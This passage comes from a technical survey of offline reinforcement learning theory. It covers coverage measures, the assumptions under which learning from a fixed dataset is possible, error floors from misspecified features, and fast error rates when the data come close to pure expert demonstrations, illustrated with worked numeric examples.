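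C_φ = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. For large n, the error in the predicted return is at most of the order of

V_max/(1−γ) · √(C_φ/n),

where V_max is the largest possible return and logarithms are left out. The number of features does not appear in the leading term.

Let B be the matrix that best predicts φ′ from φ by linear regression on the data. If the discounted sum φ₀ + γBφ₀ + γ²B²φ₀ + … converges, let m be that sum multiplied by 1−γ. Then C_φ = mᵀΣ⁻¹m. This is the mean-feature measure of coverage, except that m is computed from linearly predicted features instead of the features along the policy's true path. Under Bellman completeness the prediction is exact, so the two measures coincide.

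C_φ can be much larger than the standard measure. In an example with one feature and two states, state 1 has feature 0.5 and leads to state 2, which has feature 1 and leads back to itself. The data contain only transitions from state 1, and the policy starts in state 2. The covariance is Σ = 0.25 and the policy's true average feature is 1, so the standard measure is 1/0.25 = 4 whatever the discount. But the feature doubles in every transition in the data, so B = 2. For γ = 0.4, the discounted sum gives m = 0.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 3, and C_φ = 9/0.25 = 36. The method then estimates the value of state 2 as ten times the average reward in state 1, which also multiplies the noise in that average by ten.

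For γ = 0.5, A is zero and C_φ is infinite. Linearity then forces the reward in state 1 to be 0 whatever the value of state 2, so even unlimited data would not determine the policy's return.

The same calculation explains the hub example of Wang and colleagues. Action 1 takes every ordinary state to the hub, so B multiplies the hub's feature vector by √k at each step, although the true feature vector never changes. With d = 8 and H = 10, the predicted vector at the last step is 512 times too long. Its coverage is 8 × 512², or about 2.1 million. Dividing that by the 10,000 transitions gives a variance of about 210, whose square root matches the error of 14.5.

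A learner can estimate A, Σ and φ₀ from the data to check coverage before trusting the prediction, but it cannot verify that Q^π is linear. The coverage measure is at most 1 in a favourable case that resembles evaluating a steady expert. This requires that the features include a constant, that their average is the same in the data, one step later and at the start of an episode, and that the discounted sum converges. The guarantee applies to evaluating one given policy. Searching for a good policy would require the Q-function of every candidate to be linear.

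### Which combinations of assumptions suffice

"Possible" in the table means that a polynomial number of samples is enough, whatever the number of states; it does not refer to computing time. If learning from separate transitions is impossible when every policy's Q-function is linear, it is also impossible when only Q⋆ is assumed to be linear.

One entry differs from the published summary by Tkachuk and colleagues. Citing Liu and colleagues, they mark policy learning as impossible when the data are trajectories with all-policy concentrability and only Q⋆ is realizable. But the theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes coverage of the optimal policy alone, so it does not prove impossibility under the stronger coverage assumption.

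| What the class represents | What the data cover | Form of the data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | comparison policy | either | possible (Jin and colleagues) |
| Linear Bellman completeness | all policies | separate transitions | possible (Che, citing work from 2008) |
| Linear Bellman completeness, linear deterministic rewards | comparison policy | separate transitions | possible (Golowich and Moitra) |
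| Q⋆, in a complete but nonlinear class | optimal policy | either | impossible (Liu and colleagues) |
| Q-functions of all policies, linear | all feature directions | separate transitions | impossible (Wang and colleagues) |
| Q-functions of all policies, linear | all policies | separate transitions | impossible (Foster and colleagues) |
| Q-functions of all policies, linear | all policies | trajectories | possible; evaluation needs the expert's action probabilities (Tkachuk and colleagues) |
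| Q-functions of all policies, linear | comparison policy | trajectories | unknown; none of these results decides it |
| Q⋆ only | all policies | trajectories | unknown for policy learning |
| Q-function of the evaluated policy only | all policies | trajectories | impossible for evaluation (Jia and co-authors) |
| Q-function of the evaluated policy only, linear | finite feature-dynamics coverage | separate transitions | possible for evaluation (Amortila and colleagues) |

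## The error that more data does not remove

As a dataset with recorded rewards grows without limit, the loss from finite data disappears, but the other two sources of loss can remain. Feature directions that the data does not cover leave a coverage floor, and features that cannot represent the true values leave an approximation floor. The hub example needed exponentially many samples despite exact features, but it has no floor because it can be solved with a large enough dataset.

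### Directions the demonstrations never show

Take the three-action problem again, with a1 = (1,0), a2 = (0,1), a3 = (0.8,0.6) and rewards between 0 and 1. The expert always plays a1, which is worth 0.5. The data fix the first coefficient at 0.5, but the second could be anything from 0 to 1. Here are the two extreme cases:

| Action | Low world | High world |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 |
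| a3 | 0.4 | 1 |

Both worlds generate the same data, so a learner must choose its actions with the same probabilities in both. It has no reason to play a2, since a3 is at least as good in either world. If it plays a3 with probability q and a1 otherwise, it loses 0.1q to the best action in the low world and 0.5(1−q) in the high world. The two losses are equal at q = 5/6, where both are 0.083, and any other q makes one of them larger. Every learner therefore loses at least 0.083 to the best action in at least one of the worlds, however many demonstrations it has.

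Copying the expert does as well as the expert in both worlds, but 0.5 worse than the best action in the high world. The gamble of playing a3 with probability 5/6 does 0.083 worse than the expert in the low world. A learner that must never do worse than the expert therefore has to play a1, as pessimistic value iteration does, even though the gamble has a smaller worst-case loss against the best action.

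More generally, let u be a direction with uᵀφ = 0 at every recorded pair. The coefficient vectors w and w + tu then fit the data equally well for any t, but in a one-step problem their predicted returns for a policy π differ by t·uᵀφ^π. Only the bounds on the rewards limit t. For a3, uᵀφ is 0.6 and t ranges over an interval of length 1, so the value of a3 can lie anywhere in an interval of length 0.6.

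In longer problems, the data can also lack information about the next state. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) gives an example in which the data contain transitions out of one state but none out of the state that follows it. The reward in the second state is unknown, so the value of the first is unknown too, even though the features can represent that value exactly. Complete expert episodes avoid this problem when the goal is to evaluate the expert, because they also record what happened in the next state, which separately sampled transitions may not do.

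### How a small misfit grows with the horizon

Now let the data cover everything relevant, but let the features be slightly wrong. Let ιₕ be, as before, the backup of the learner's next-step estimate minus its current estimate Q̂ₕ. For a greedy learner, the three-term split from pessimistic value iteration gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ιₕ] − ∑ₕ 𝔼_π̂[ιₕ],

because the optimization error is never positive. Suppose that some linear function lies within ε of each backup at every state-action pair. With unlimited data, least squares finds the linear function with the smallest average squared error on the data, so 𝔼_D[ιₕ²] ≤ ε². If neither π nor π̂ visits any pair more than C times as often as the data contain it, then

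( 𝔼_π[ιₕ] )² ≤ 𝔼_π[ιₕ²] ≤ C · 𝔼_D[ιₕ²] ≤ Cε²,

and the same holds for π̂. Each policy contributes at most √C·ε per step, so

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2H√C·ε.

*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a bound of this form. With H = 10, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4 out of a maximum return of 10. With C = 100, it is at most 2.

The classical analysis of fitted value iteration, by Munos and Szepesvári, covers discounted problems. The learner repeats the regression many times, each time fitting the backup of its previous estimate. As *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result, the part of the loss due to the features is at most

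2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · ε,

if the errors are root mean squares. The horizon enters twice. The errors of successive regressions add up to a value error of order ε/(1−γ), and acting greedily on wrong values can repeat the resulting mistake at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the other two parts of the bound: the effect of the starting guess shrinks geometrically with the number of iterations, and the sampling error shrinks like 1/√N with N samples. Neither more iterations nor more samples reduce the ε term.

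Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q⋆ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, removed one factor of the horizon from the error bound by having the learner minimize an estimate of the Bellman error directly. With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and a per-step error of ε = 0.01, the classical bound is 3.6 and theirs is 0.4. The bound for fitted Q-iteration in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) is too loose to be informative at this scale. It has (1−γ)³ in the denominator and doubles ε, so the same numbers give 72, although no return can exceed 10.

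### When least squares puts its error in the wrong place

The factor √C is not just a weakness of the proof. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that least squares can produce a squared error of nearly Cε² on the new distribution, even with infinite data and a function in the class that is never off by more than ε. Their example uses a class of two functions, but the effect also appears with a single linear feature:

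| Pair | Feature | Share of data | True reward | Prediction, coefficient 1 | Prediction, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 0.1 | 99% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| rare | 0.9 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

A coefficient of 1 is off by 0.1 on both pairs. Least squares gives 1.5, which halves the error on the common pair and lowers the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.0055, but raises the error on the rare pair from 0.1 to 0.55. If a third action has its own feature, plenty of data and a reward of 0.95, the learner picks the rare action instead and gets 0.15 less reward. Pessimism does not prevent this, because its penalty accounts only for noise and vanishes as the data grow.

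Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy fix the problem with disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate f with every other candidate g, but only on the data points where their predictions differ by at least 3ε, and picks the f that loses by the least in its worst comparison. In the example, the predictions from coefficients 1 and 1.5 differ by only 0.05 on the common pair, so the method ignores that pair. They differ by 0.45 on the rare pair, where 1.5 is clearly worse. The coefficients the method does not rule out give predictions that are off by at most 0.15 on the rare pair. In general, the squared error with unlimited data is at most 17ε², whatever C is.

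In offline reinforcement learning, the method reduces the approximation term from order √C·ε/(1−γ) to order ε/(1−γ). The guarantee requires all-policy concentrability, and no efficient algorithm is known. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy also explain that feature coverage is not enough, because earlier lower bounds extend to this setting and make the √C factor unavoidable if C compares only feature directions.

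The one-feature example shows why. Suppose the rare pair never appears in the data, and the common pair is worth 0.05. If the linear fit were exact, the rare pair would be worth 0.45. But if the fit may be off by 0.1, every coefficient from −0.5 to 1.5 is consistent with the data, and the rare pair could be worth anything from 0 to 1, even though the data cover its feature direction.

A learner that only has to match the expert can avoid the concentrability factor if it knows ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a misfit of at most ε shifts a least-squares prediction by at most ε√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). Adding ε(1 + √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)) to the penalty therefore makes the scores pessimistic again. In an approximately linear MDP with unlimited data, the earlier proof then bounds the loss against π by

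2ε ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ 1 + √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) ].

The expert's expected width in its own data is at most √d, so the learned policy's value falls short of the expert's by at most 2Hε(1 + √d). For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.83. However, ε is rarely known in advance, as *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) points out about an earlier pessimistic method.

### The smallest achievable multiplier

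Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári studied how small any method can make the multiplier when evaluating a single policy. They define the approximation factor as the error of the value function estimated from unlimited data, divided by the error of the best linear fit.

The two-state example from the discussion of feature-dynamics coverage shows how large the factor can be. The data come only from state 1, whose feature is half that of state 2. With a discount of 0.4 and a recorded reward of 0.05, two worlds fit these data:

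| | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Error of the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| World B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

In world A the values are exactly linear, so the best fit has no error and any answer other than 0.50 for state 2 has an infinite factor. A learner that answers 0.50 is off by 0.15 in world B, which is 15 times the error of the best fit. The criterion is severe, since a learner that answered 0.425 would be off by only 0.075 in both worlds. But 0.075 is still 7.5 times the error of the best fit in world B, and more data from state 1 would not help.

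Their general result uses the matrix A from least-squares temporal-difference evaluation. If the error is measured at the worst state, the method's factor is at most

1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. Here A = 0.05, so the bound is 29. For discounts above about 0.7, they proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems.

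Full coverage of the states makes the factor much smaller. If the learner observes only the features of each state, the best possible factor is 2/(1−γ). The learner can achieve this by merging states that have the same feature vector and solving the smaller model, though this takes many samples if there are many distinct feature vectors. A learner that can also tell the states apart can build a table of values that converges to the true values as the data grows.

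### A square-root loss under single-policy coverage

The bounds so far grow in proportion to ε. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this proportionality fails when the features are only approximately Bellman complete and the data cover only the comparison policy. Here ε is the inherent Bellman error, scaled so that the Bellman backup of every linear function with values between −1 and 1 lies within ε/2 of some linear function at every state-action pair.

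Their algorithm adapts the pessimistic actor-critic method. The critic needs backups under the actor's policy to be linear, whereas completeness concerns only backups that take a maximum over actions. Golowich and Moitra connect the two by differentiation. For a coefficient vector w, let

G(w) = 𝔼[ maxₐ′ φ(s′,a′)ᵀw ],

where s′ is the state that follows (s,a). Under completeness, G(w) is linear in φ(s,a) for every w. Its gradient with respect to w is the expected feature vector of the greedy action at s′, and differentiation preserves linearity in φ(s,a). So backups under a greedy policy are linear as well, which is what the critic needs. The exponential weighting of the earlier actor-critic method does not have this property.

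When ε is positive, G is only close to a linear function, and two functions can be close while having very different slopes. The actor therefore adds random Gaussian noise of size σ to w before it picks the greedy action. This averages G over nearby values of w and limits the error in the slope to order ε/σ, but the noise itself costs about σ, because the actor sometimes passes over the best action. The total, σ + ε/σ, is smallest at σ = √ε, where it equals 2√ε. The full bound, up to constants and logarithms, is

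J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ( d^{3/2}BH√ε + dBH/√n ) · (H + C_D),

where B bounds the length of the coefficient vectors and C_D is the sum over steps of √((φ^π)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ^π). It holds for every comparison policy π, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. For ε = 0 it was the first guarantee for linear Bellman completeness under single-policy coverage. The constants are large. For the expert, C_D is at most H, so with d = H = 10 and B = 1, a floor of 0.1 requires ε to be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

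Golowich and Moitra then proved that no algorithm can improve on √ε, even with two steps, two features and four actions. In their example, the second-step reward coefficients are either (1, 1) or (−1, 1), and the data do not show which. At the second step, one action has features (1, 1 + δ) and the other has (−1, 1 − δ), where δ depends on the state and may be negative. A coin flip between the two actions is worth 1, because the unknown first coefficient cancels out. If δ is 0.005, picking the action with the larger second feature is worth either 2.005 or 0.005, depending on that coefficient.

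Near δ = 0, the learner cannot rely on the sign of δ, because the data and a small inherent Bellman error are consistent both with transitions to a state with slightly positive δ and with transitions to one with slightly negative δ. It therefore has to mix the two actions. But when δ is about √ε, a learner that ignores the second feature loses about √ε, so it has to use that feature. The example connects these cases by a chain of about 1/√ε states, with δ rising by ε from each state to the next. Somewhere along the chain, the learner's behaviour must change by about √ε between neighbouring states that it cannot reliably tell apart, and with an unfavourable first coefficient this change causes a loss of the same order.

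For ε = 0.0001, the floor is of order 0.01, and halving it requires features four times as accurate. In most other settings the loss is linear in ε, so it would be of order 0.0001. These settings include fitted value iteration with data that cover all states, and learning with exploration. For example, the regret bound in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gains a term proportional to the inherent Bellman error in each episode. A fixed dataset can also give a loss linear in ε under the stronger assumption that the backups under every policy the actor might use are approximately linear in the features.

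The lower bound compares the learner with a policy that is not optimal. Golowich and Moitra left open whether the loss becomes linear in ε when the data cover the optimal policy and the learner is compared with it. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, removed the limit B on the coefficient vectors, which they consider restrictive. But their learner explores, the transitions are deterministic and completeness is exact, so their result does not answer the offline question.

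### Telling the two floors apart

A practitioner can detect a coverage floor from the features alone by computing √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for the actions a candidate policy would take, first with a quarter of the data and then with all of it. The value halves in covered directions, but it stays at 0.6 for a3 when the data contain only a1.

Detecting an approximation floor requires the recorded rewards and next states. The squared difference between an estimate f and its regression targets also includes noise from the random next state, so it is not enough by itself. Jiang and Xie describe a correction, going back to Antos and co-authors, that fits the same targets with a richer class of functions and subtracts the squared error of that fit from the squared error of f. If the richer class contains the backup Tf, the difference estimates 𝔼_D[(f − Tf)²]. In the example with the common and the rare pair, the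 richer class can be a table, and the difference settles at 0.0055. With exact features it would shrink towards zero like 1/n.

This average can hide a large error on a small part of the data. The square root of 0.0055 is about 0.07, but the error on the rare pair is 0.55. Computing the difference separately for the pairs that the candidate policy would visit often helps reveal such errors. The test also cannot detect a misfit at pairs missing from the data, so a result near zero does not show that the features are adequate there.

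Some of the misfit can be removed without new features. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the error of an estimated value function into two parts. Calibration error is the systematic Bellman error among states with the same predicted value, and adjusting the predictions afterwards can remove it. Refinement error comes from states that share a predicted value but have different true values, which this adjustment cannot separate. The bound multiplies the total by √C/(1−γ), where C measures the shift from the data distribution. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce the refinement error with a second model that predicts where the first is wrong. If the second model learns from one-step targets, its guarantee again contains an inherent Bellman error.

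### What a larger feature set changes

Adding features can only improve the best linear fit to a given function, but it can also expose a coverage floor that a smaller set of features hid. Suppose the learner in the a1-only problem uses just the first feature. Its one-dimensional covariance is 1, so every direction appears covered, and it fits the data perfectly. Now suppose there is a fourth action with features (1.2, −0.6), worth 0.6 in the low world and 0 in the high world. The one-feature learner predicts 0.6 with a penalty of 0.04, so it plays the new action and earns 0.5 less than the expert in the high world. With both features, the penalty is 0.6 and the learner stays with a1. Including the second feature reveals that the data do not determine the new action's value, though it does not help estimate that value.

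Extra features can also increase the inherent Bellman error, because a larger function class can lose completeness. Consider a two-step problem where every reward is zero, "left" leads to state u, "right" leads to state v, and both actions have feature 1. With no features at the second step, the only function there is zero, and completeness holds. Adding a second-step feature that is 1 in u and 0 in v creates a function whose backup is 1 for left and 0 for right. The best linear fit to this backup is off by 0.5, although the true values are still all zero. Giving left and right separate features at the first step restores completeness, so adding features at one step may require adding them at earlier steps too.

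Adding features can also increase the multiplier. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), the error at a single point can reach order √d·ε in linear problems. If this worst case applies, increasing d from 10 to 40 doubles the multiplier, so the larger feature set lowers the floor only if it more than halves ε. The paper also shows that the multiplier in the offline setting grows only logarithmically for some kernel classes, which correspond to infinitely many features with rapidly decreasing weights.

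Choosing among feature sets from the data alone is harder than in supervised learning, where a held-out sample is enough. For one-step problems with linear features, Lee and colleagues bound a pessimistic learner's loss by an approximation error plus the product of a term for the number of features and a term for coverage of the comparison policy. They proved that no selection method can always come close to the best trade-off among these three quantities. If the practitioner ignores any one of them, some methods nearly achieve the best trade-off between the other two.

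## How the error shrinks as the data approach pure expert data

The pessimistic bounds fall like 1/√n even if an optimal policy generated every recorded episode, because the error bars for that policy shrink no faster. But with such data a learner hardly needs to estimate rewards, and its loss can fall like 1/n. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyzed the cases between pure expert data and mixed data using C*, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the data distribution, which is 1 for pure expert data. They assume a deterministic optimal policy, and their n counts independent samples instead of trajectories.

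### Why copying can beat estimating

If the expert always plays the best action in a one-step problem with S states and rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that repeats the recorded action can choose a worse action only in states missing from the data. A state with probability p is missing from all n samples with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1−p)ⁿ to the expected loss. This is at most about 0.37/n for every p, so the total expected loss is at most about 0.37·S/n.

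If the data instead contain two actions about equally often, the learner has to compare their average rewards and can lose about 1/√n, as in the hard example for pessimistic value iteration.

The expected loss is the loss from a wrong choice times the probability of making it. The standard analysis of pessimism bounds only the loss from a wrong choice. Near-expert data also make a wrong choice unlikely, and an analysis has to use this to get a rate better than 1/√n.

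### A single state

With one state, 1/C* is the share of the data in which the best action appears. The pessimistic learner's loss is of order √(C*/n), and no algorithm improves on this when C* is at least 2. When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and the learner can ignore the rewards and play the most common action. Its expected loss is then at most

exp( −n·[ log(C*/2) − ½ log(C*−1) ] ).

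For C* = 1.5, the bracket is about 0.059, so the bound is 0.003 with 100 samples and about 10⁻²⁶ with 1,000. The pessimistic rate √(C*/n) is still 0.04 with 1,000 samples. But when C* is above 2, a bad action may make up most of the data, and then playing the most common action fails however large n is.

A very large pessimism penalty makes the learner choose the most frequently recorded action, and a very small one makes it choose the action with the highest average reward. No single penalty makes the loss shrink exponentially in n at C* = 1.5 and as fast as 1/√n at C* = 6. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the exponential rate requires a penalty that grows like a power of n, and that at C* = 6 such a penalty makes the loss shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

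### Many states

With two or more states, pessimism adapts to the data without knowing C*. Up to logarithms, its loss is at most of order

√( S(C*−1)/n ) + S/n,

and a lower bound of the same form holds for every C* ≥ 1.

The proof divides the states by how often they and their best actions appear in the data. If a state is very rare, or its best action never appears, the learner's error there may be as large as possible, but such states add only about S/n to the total error. In a state where the best action appears ten times as often as all the others combined, every other action has a penalty more than three times as large as the best action's. The learner then almost certainly picks the best action, however small its advantage in reward.

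Only the remaining states require comparing rewards, and their total probability is at most of order C*−1 because there is too little non-expert data for it to be larger. If one of these states has probability p, it has about np samples, so its reward estimates have an uncertainty of about 1/√(np). Weighted by p, this adds about √(p/n) to the loss. The total loss from these states is largest when their probability is spread evenly over all S states, which gives √(S(C*−1)/n).

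Here is the formula for 100 states, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| C* | Non-expert share of the data, at most | √(S(C*−1)/n), n = 10,000 | S/n | Total | Total with n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.053 |

Quadrupling the data cuts the loss by a factor of 4 for pure expert data, but only by a factor of 2.3 at C* = 1.1. With 10,000 samples, the two terms are equal at C* = 1.01, so about 1% of stray actions is enough to double the loss. For any fixed C* above 1, the loss stops shrinking like 1/n at around S/(C*−1) samples, which is 1,000 for C* = 1.1.

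The constants in the theorem are large. With two actions and 100 recordings of an action, the penalty is about 17, although rewards never exceed 1, so the learner effectively ranks actions by how often they appear in the data.

Always playing each state's most common action in the data fails when there are many states. At C* = 1.1, the data can contain the wrong action as often as the best one in a tenth of the states, and only the best action elsewhere. If slightly fewer states contain both actions, the wrong action can be the more common one in those states. The learner then loses almost 0.1 if the wrong action earns 1 less than the best one. In general, the loss can stay near C*−1 however much data there is. In this example, a learner that compares rewards soon finds the better action.

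### Longer episodes

For discounted problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a loss of order S/((1−γ)⁴n) when C* is within about 1/n of 1, and √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵n)) otherwise. Their lower bound is

S/((1−γ)²n) + √( S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³n) ).

When the data fall between near-perfect expert data and clearly mixed data, the upper bound on the error contains C* where the lower bound contains C*−1. With 100 states, 10,000 samples and C* = 1.1, the upper bound is 0.105 and the lower bound is 0.042, leaving out the powers of 1−γ.

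They conjectured that pessimistic value iteration already achieves the lower rate, but the proof for one-step problems does not extend to several steps. In a one-step problem, the best action gets the highest score if it appears often enough in the data. Over several steps, an action's score also includes a pessimistic estimate of the next state's value. If the best action leads to a state with little data and a worse action leads to one with plenty, the worse action can score higher even though it is rare in the data.

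They confirmed the conjecture in a three-step example with two states per step and two actions, where the best action appears at least nine times as often as the other. Their proof splits the states by how much the two actions differ in value. If the difference is below about √((C*−1)/n), a mistake loses little value. If it is above, the learner picks the better action with high probability.

Later work improved the dependence on the horizon. Chen and colleagues present a 2024 theorem by Gen Li and co-authors that reduces the loss to order √(SC*/((1−γ)³n)) for any sample size. The bound improves because the penalty follows the estimated variance of the next state's value and the algorithm reuses the whole dataset in every iteration instead of splitting it. For γ = 0.9, S = 100 and C* = 1.1, a loss of 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 110,000 samples by this formula and 11 million by the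 earlier one. For episodes of fixed length H, a loss of ε takes on the order of H³SC*/ε² trajectories.

This settles the horizon factor for mixed data but leaves the conjecture open, because the new upper bound still contains C* and the matching lower bound in the monograph by Chen and colleagues assumes C* > 2.

### What changes with linear features

In the tabular setting, pessimistic value iteration gives a large penalty to any action that never appears in the data for a given state. With linear features, data from other states can shrink that penalty, so the algorithm may choose a different action than a perfect expert would.

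Suppose a one-step problem has three states. State A occurs with probability 0.2, and its only action has features (1,0). State B occurs with probability 0.6, and its only action has features (0,1). State C occurs with probability 0.2 and has two actions, one with each feature vector, and the action with features (1,0) is better by a small amount g. An optimal expert records 10,000 plays, 4,000 with features (1,0) and 6,000 with (0,1).

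Here C* = 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.0158 for (1,0) and 0.0129 for (0,1). If g is below the difference, 0.0029, the learner picks the wrong action in state C, even though the expert chose the right one in all 2,000 recorded visits. For a fixed g, the learner picks the right action once n is large enough. But the threshold on g shrinks only like 1/√n, so the worst-case loss shrinks at the same rate.

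The lower bound of Jin and colleagues does not rule out an error rate faster than 1/√n near C* = 1, because the two competing actions appear equally often in the data of its hard example. Still, no rate in terms of C*−1 appears to be known for linear features, and the existing fast rates for them need further assumptions.

### When the best action leads by a clear margin

One such assumption is a positive gap. Let Δ be the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the optimal Q-values of the best action and a suboptimal action. In a one-step problem with S states, a state with probability p has an error bar of about 1/√(np). The learner risks a mistake there only if the error bar exceeds Δ, which means that p is below 1/(nΔ²). Such a state adds at most about √(p/n) to the loss, which is less than 1/(nΔ). Summing over the states bounds the total loss by about S/(nΔ).

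With S = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 for a gap of Δ = 0.5, compared with 0.1 without the gap condition. For Δ = 0.1, the bound is also 0.1, because the gap condition improves it only when n exceeds S/Δ².

*On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to tabular problems with H steps. Ordinary pessimistic value iteration needs on the order of H⁴SC*/(εΔ) samples to reach a loss of ε, and any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²SC*/(εΔ). A gap therefore improves the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but no further in general.

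For linear MDPs, Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a loss of order

d³H⁵κ³/(Δn)

for n episodes, where 1/κ is the smallest positive probability with which the data policy visits any state-action pair at any step. Their algorithm changes pessimistic value iteration in two ways. It allows only actions that the data policy could take in the current state, and it learns a separate policy from each initial stretch of the dataset: no episodes, one episode, two episodes and so on. The output is a random choice among these policies. The guarantee also holds if the expert changed over time in response to earlier episodes.

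The proof bounds the number of mistakes by bounding how often the error bar exceeds Δ. Policy k learns from the first k−1 episodes, and the error bar for the pair recorded in episode k is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). In d dimensions, the terms φᵀΛ⁻¹φ sum to only about d·log n over the whole dataset, because each recorded pair shrinks the error bars of later pairs in similar directions. The error bar can therefore exceed Δ at most about dβ²/Δ² times, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is d³H²/Δ² when β is of order dH.

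The learner can make a mistake that loses Δ in value only when the error bar is about that large, so all such mistakes together lose about d³H²/Δ. Larger mistakes are rarer and add little. Averaging over the n policies gives the factor 1/n. The powers of κ come from converting between the states in the data and the states the learned policy visits, which is possible only because the learner chooses actions the data policy could take.

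Near-expert data do not make this bound small. Since probabilities sum to 1, κ is at least the number of state-action pairs that the data policy can visit at a step, even when C* = 1. For d = H = κ = 10 and Δ = 1, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' new bound is smaller than their 1/√n bound only beyond about ten trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also proved a lower bound of κH²/(Δn), where κ here is an upper limit on the density ratio, and left open the gap between κ and κ³.

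Their assumption that the learner knows which actions the data policy could take in every state is also strong. If the expert is deterministic, this knowledge reveals the expert's whole policy, including in states missing from the data, so the learner could solve the three-state example without any demonstrations.

### Zero loss from a finite dataset

In the counting argument, some states can always be too rare for accurate estimates. Two further conditions remove this obstacle. The optimal action must be unique in every state that the optimal policy visits, and the features of the optimal actions in all states that the data policy reaches must lie in the span of the features that the optimal policy uses.

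Under these conditions, the data cover every relevant feature direction, because they cover the optimal policy and its features span the other directions. The error bars of all optimal actions then shrink like 1/√n, and so does the bound on the learned policy's value loss in each state the data policy can reach. If this bound is 20/√n and the gap is 0.1, the bound drops below the gap after 40,000 episodes. A suboptimal action loses at least the gap in value, so from then on, with high probability, the learned policy chooses only optimal actions in these states and its loss is exactly zero.

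Nguyen-Tang and colleagues give a formula for the threshold, which grows as κ increases and as Δ or the smallest positive eigenvalue of the optimal policy's feature covariance decreases. For d = H = κ = 10, Δ = 1 and an optimal policy that uses all ten feature directions, the threshold is at least of order 10²⁴ episodes. The theorem therefore guarantees a finite threshold, but one that may be too large to reach in practice.

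*On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for the tabular setting, with a simpler threshold. Under a stronger coverage condition with constant P, about H³/(PΔ²) samples are enough to reach any target loss, however small.

### Fast rates from staying close to the expert

A learner can also get a 1/n rate without a gap if its objective penalizes departures from the data policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The regularized objective is

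expected reward − (1/η)·KL,

where a larger η means weaker regularization. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the learner's actions, and forward KL averages it over the data policy's actions.

The regularized objective changes the rate because its optimal policy varies smoothly with the rewards. Suppose the data policy plays two actions equally often and the first is better by 0.01, but the learner estimates that the second is better by 0.01. Without regularization, the learner always plays the second action and loses 0.01. With η = 1 and either kind of KL, the optimal policy plays the better action with probability 0.5025 and the learner plays it with probability 0.4975, so the learner loses only 0.00005 on the regularized objective. Halving both the true and the estimated reward differences halves the unregularized loss but cuts the regularized loss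 to a quarter. Since estimation errors shrink like 1/√n, the regularized loss shrinks like 1/n.

For one-step problems with reverse-KL regularization, earlier work had shown that a number of samples of order 1/ε is enough to reach error ε, even when the data cover only the optimal policy for the regularized objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for forward KL, where the previous upper bound was of order 1/ε². Its pessimistic algorithm needs of order ηC²SA/ε samples, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and C bounds the ratio of the optimal regularized policy's action probabilities to the data policy's. Any algorithm needs at least of order ηSA/ε samples. With η = 1, C = 2, S = 100, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 400,000 and 100,000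 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With linear rewards, the upper bound becomes ηC·D²·d/ε, where D² is the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over the regularized optimal policy's actions. The bound therefore depends on feature coverage instead of the number of states and actions, but it still depends on the density ratio C.

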